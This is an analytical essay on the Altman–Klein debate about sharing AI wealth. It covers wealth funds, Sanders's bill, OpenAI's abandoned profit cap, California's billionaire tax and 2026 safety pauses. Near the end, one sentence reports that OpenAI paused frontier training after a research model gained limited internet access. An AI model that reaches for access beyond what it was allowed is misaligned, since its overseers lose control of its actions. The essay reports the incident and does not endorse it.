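OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026, when it proposed a public wealth fund. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. Citizens would receive the returns while the fund kept the assets, so payments would start small. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together who would put up the money, whereas Altman's essay had named both the taxpayers and the rate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's document also included ideas for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

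OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." They were still some way from becoming a bill in June, when OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on 18 June that would make each large AI company issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. This would halve existing holders' stake at once, while Altman's tax would take about 28 years to do the same. The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, including data centers, computing hardware, robotics and the largest models. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares,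 whereas Altman would distribute shares to individual citizens.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year, and it is unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends. Because the fund would own half of the shares and other shareholders would receive the same dividends on the rest, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many of them were not yet profitable. Altman's plan avoids this problem by giving people shares they can sell.

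Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news service, expected the bill to drive AI companies abroad, although it contains rules against that. Roll Call reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In August, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, still listed one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

Public ownership also had some support on the right. President Donald Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies. He had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for doing this across the AI industry, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5% stake, according to CNN's *OpenAI in talks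 to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). The talks were at an early stage (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% too, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

By December OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered its target after investors showed less interest than it expected. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the round was still incomplete, so this is an asking price. At that price, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $250 to each of the 250 million adults in Altman's plan. If a fund kept the stake and paid out 5% of its value annually, each adult would receive $12.50 a year.

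The same stake in every company that Sanders's bill covers would be worth about $700 billion by his office's estimate, or $2,800 per adult, and would pay each adult $140 a year. The tax in Altman's essay would take as much from each company over two years and then continue. It would also apply to land and to large companies outside AI.

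## Klein's objection: power comes before policy

Klein said he would probably agree with Altman that sharing out ownership was better than sharing out income. His objection was that nobody might be able to pass the necessary tax in the economy Altman described. In *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, his argument has four steps:

1. AI makes the owners of companies and land more powerful as well as richer.
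2. Taxing those owners heavily requires enough political power to overcome their resistance.
3. Their power starts growing as soon as the technology spreads, and they can use it to gain more wealth and more power.
4. The country therefore has to settle the politics before the technology arrives.

Klein summed up his objection by saying that "policy reflects power" and does not precede it. Workers have often won concessions by striking, but a strike puts little pressure on an owner who can run the business with AI. Workers would still have their votes, so the argument depends on how far money can outweigh the number of voters in politics.

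Klein doubted that Congress could act in time. He did not know how it would pass even basic climate legislation, and one of the two main parties had pledged never to raise taxes. On AI, he thought Washington discussed little except biased algorithms, competition with China and computing power for universities. Altman had seen the same thing, and said officials lost interest when he raised anything further in the future.

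Klein turned out to be too pessimistic about climate legislation. In August 2022, with no Republican votes, Congress passed a large climate law that also set a minimum tax on big companies' profits. But in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of the law's clean-energy subsidies. A dividend meant to replace wages would have to survive many such changes of government.

### Popularity and timing

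Altman's first reply, in the essay, was that politicians who backed the Fund early would become "enormously popular". He compared the moment to the Great Depression, when Franklin Roosevelt created a safety net that had seemed impossible five years earlier.

Klein has since described how such sudden changes happen. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that Congress tends to do nothing until something goes badly wrong, and then turns to whatever ideas are available. He advised people worried about AI to have detailed proposals ready and to get to know the officials who would need them. So Altman's essay has a use even if no legislature would pass its plan today. But Klein also said that policy never stays ahead of exponential progress.

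The comparison with Roosevelt has a weakness too. The Depression destroyed much of the wealth and standing of the people who might have resisted him. An AI boom could put people out of work while making the owners richer, which would give the owners more money to defend their position.

### Shares and votes

Altman's second reply was that handing out shares, unlike cash, "actually transfers some of the power over time". Whether it does depends on the shares' voting rights, which the essay doesn't mention. An ordinary share gives its owner a right to income, through dividends and the sale price, and a vote on directors and major decisions. A company can separate the two by issuing shares with no vote, or by giving its founders shares with ten votes each.

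Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns 20 of them with ten votes each. The founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. If the company issues 2.5% more shares every year to the public, with one vote each, the public will have received half of all the shares after 28 years. The founder will still have 200 of 380 votes, or 53%, enough to outvote everyone else combined.

Equal voting rights would help, but 250 million people with tiny holdings could not easily act together, and those without wages would have to sell. Sanders's bill deals with this by having a single commission vote the public's shares. That would transfer real power, but to people chosen by the government, and Klein was wary of that too. He said he would not have wanted Donald Trump or China running one of these systems.

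Klein immediately pointed out that the transfer also cannot begin until the law has passed. Altman said this was far outside his expertise and asked what it would take to pass such a law. Klein did not know, and was not sure it could be done. Altman later conceded, "if there is a big bug in my thinking, this is likely it."

### Trillionaires

Altman objected to the slogan that billionaires should not exist. He said he would welcome trillionaires "if they were paying a lot of tax". He imagined a scientist whose invention gives everyone 20 more years of healthy life and creates $100 trillion of value. He would cheer if the scientist kept $1 trillion of it.

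Klein answered that nobody would abandon such an invention because it paid only $50 billion. He thought the rest of the money would do far more good for people at risk of dying from malaria, and that a trillion dollars would give one person too much power. When Altman asked who would decide how much someone could keep, Klein said it would be settled through politics.

Altman's example is a good defense of rewarding inventors, but it does not address the power that comes with the reward. The scientist keeps only 1% of the value created but could still outspend every political party. Altman's own tax would do little about this. If the scientist held the $1 trillion in a company that never grew, the 2.5% annual tax would take about 121 years to reduce it to $50 billion. If the company grew faster than 2.5% a year, the fortune would grow despite the tax.

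Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, five years after the interview, when SpaceX sold shares to the public. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that his fortune fell from $1.32 trillion to $957 billion within eight days, reached a low of $683.6 billion in August and was back at $1.04 trillion in early October. On 3 December the Bloomberg index put it above $900 billion, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). Two days earlier, Forbes had estimated it at $890 billion, with Jeff Bezos second at $377 billion, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). So nobody was a trillionaire in early December 2026, though a rise in SpaceX's value could change that.

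Part of this wealth comes from AI. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in the year, and Burleigh reports that analysts were recommending the shares partly because of future AI products.

### California's vote on a billionaire tax

Klein doubted that the very rich would accept high taxes, whatever they said about them. He noted that Bezos and Bill Gates lived in Seattle, in a state without an income tax, and that Musk had moved to Texas. Altman suspected that Musk left California mainly because it had become unfriendly to his businesses.

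In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The health care workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, which fits TIME's (2026) estimate that the state's billionaires were together worth over $2 trillion. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% after billionaires spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

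That spending came to about 0.4% of the tax at stake, so it was a good investment for the billionaires as a group if it cut the measure's chance of passing by even half a percentage point. The people who would have benefited from the tax had far less to spend, and opponents outspent them ten to one.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that state lawmakers cannot override the ban, so only another popular vote can remove it. The same committee had raised more than $333 million to oppose the tax and support the ban. This matches the third step of Klein's argument, because wealthy people used their money to make their wealth harder to tax.

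Political opposition also contributed to the result. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax, as did the state's teachers' association, which argued that a one-time payment would not fix the budget. Other opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. Altman's national tax, based on a company's American sales, would be harder to escape by moving. The California Democratic Party broke with Newsom and narrowly endorsed the measure (KQED, *California Democratic Party Endorses Billionaire Tax, Splitting with Newsom*). The tax still won 47% of the vote despite the opposition, so the idea is not hopeless, and the union plans to try again in 2028.

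Taxes on high incomes did better with voters. ABC News reports that Washington, the state in Klein's example, voted to keep a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. Colorado adopted a graduated income tax, and California extended its higher rates on large incomes. But someone whose fortune is in unsold shares may have little taxable income, so these taxes miss most of the wealth that Altman wanted to tax.

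### OpenAI's profit cap

Altman's third reply was that people can write rules now, while the fortunes are still hypothetical, and have them take effect later. He offered OpenAI as proof. Once its investors had earned a set return, any further returns would go to its nonprofit, an arrangement on which Altman said "the ink is dry".

OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and needed more money than donors would give. Altman told Klein that OpenAI first asked the public sector for funding and found "no interest". He thought that in a better-run country AGI would be a public project, like the Apollo program. Klein worried that anyone who raises private money has to accept the incentives that come with it.

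OpenAI meant its cap on investors' returns to limit those incentives. It announced in 2019 that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. It negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said these were in "single digits" by 2021. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the first round. The nonprofit kept control, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

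These terms lasted about four years after the interview. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise over time. In October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation involving two state attorneys general, OpenAI removed the cap. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and can now earn unlimited returns for investors. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the company and received a 26% stake, while Microsoft received 27%.

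Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
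| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the stake is better for the nonprofit up to about $1.35 trillion and worse above that. It also gives the foundation something it can sell or borrow against now. OpenAI could argue that investors would not have kept funding a company with single-digit caps when its rivals offered unlimited returns. In that case, the nonprofit might have been entitled to all the remaining profit, but there would have been very little of it.

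But the cap was meant for the most profitable outcomes, and Altman told Klein that a company with powerful AI would find it "somewhat trivial to hit". If AI creates the enormous wealth that his essay predicts, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim. Altman had also described the arrangement as "public ownership", although the public does not elect the foundation's board, which decides how to use the money.

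The history of the cap counts against Altman's third reply. A promise made in advance is reliable only if the people who gain from breaking it cannot change it. OpenAI could renegotiate the cap with its investors and regulators, and did when the sums became large. The constitutional amendment in Altman's essay would be much harder to change, but passing one requires the political power that Klein said would be missing.

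### Campaign money and support for public ownership

The AI industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

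The industry is therefore divided, which weakens Klein's picture of owners acting as one group. But these groups disagree about how to regulate AI, and a 2.5% tax on every large company might well unite them against it. Any legislator considering such a tax would know how much the industry could spend backing an opponent.

Interest in public ownership has grown in both parties, as Altman hoped. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity, the same share that Sanders proposed. Nolan (2026) writes in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that Altman had been privately suggesting government stakes to Trump's officials since early 2025. She links the growing interest to public anger about AI, including an attack on Altman's home in April.

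This is better evidence for Altman than any he could offer in 2021. It also illustrates Klein's point about power, because OpenAI could easily accept the terms it was discussing with the administration. Nolan observes that giving up a small stake before selling shares to the public would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it a lot of political goodwill. The compulsory 50% transfer had no comparable support in the White House or Congress.

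### Dignity and status

Klein considered money the easier half of the problem. If the politics allowed it, he said, he and five tax experts could work out how to distribute income, but distributing dignity and status would be "unbelievably harder". He liked the idea that wage labor might be a stage humanity could leave behind, but thought doing so would require cultural as well as economic change. Altman agreed completely.

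Klein added that under capitalism status follows money, so a society that gets the money wrong will get the status wrong too. An equal payment of $13,600 to everyone would let a person who had nothing refuse a humiliating job or leave a bad marriage, which matters a great deal for dignity. But it would leave everybody in the same order of wealth, and status depends partly on that order. It also wouldn't replace the respect people get for being good at their work.

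Klein also thought inequality could hold back the technology itself. He mentioned the anger in San Francisco when Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, gave a large sum to a hospital that then took his name. Klein did not object to the gift, but he thought the reaction showed how unequal wealth can damage relations between the public and the industry. He suggested that a society might need much more equality before it would accept rapid technological change, because people who expect no benefit from AI have little reason to let regulators approve it. Altman said they were "in perfect agreement" on this point, and that the heads of the largest technology companies already had too much power.

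### Who decides about AGI

Altman told Klein that AGI "for sure should not be in the hands of a company, certainly not ours". He understood why a listener would ask what gave him the right to decide, and thought everybody should have a say. But he had no institution to propose. He said nobody had ever worked out what global democratic government would look like, and that OpenAI was trying some experiments. Klein was uncomfortable with both private and state control.

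Altman worried most about a race in which developers of very powerful systems skip safety work for fear of finishing second. He hoped that the few companies able to build such systems would agree to give one another time. His model was the biologists who, in the 1970s, held off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had agreed on safety rules. Those scientists mostly worked at universities and had no investors waiting for a product. Altman also admitted that companies could do little if the race was between governments.

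In 2026 two of the companies did slow down, but separately. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

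These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while without collapsing, which was not obvious in 2021. But they achieve much less than a joint agreement would. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. OpenAI now wants an international organization that could slow development when safety requires it. Nolan reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist called for one in June.

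Klein told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that "We're going to slow you down" would not win a political fight. He preferred requiring companies to meet a standard before releasing a product, such as being able to explain how a model reaches its answers. He also wanted to make them liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Either rule would slow every developer at once and give the public a reason it could understand. He was less confident about outside audits, because the auditors he had spoken to did not seem to understand the models well enough to certify them.
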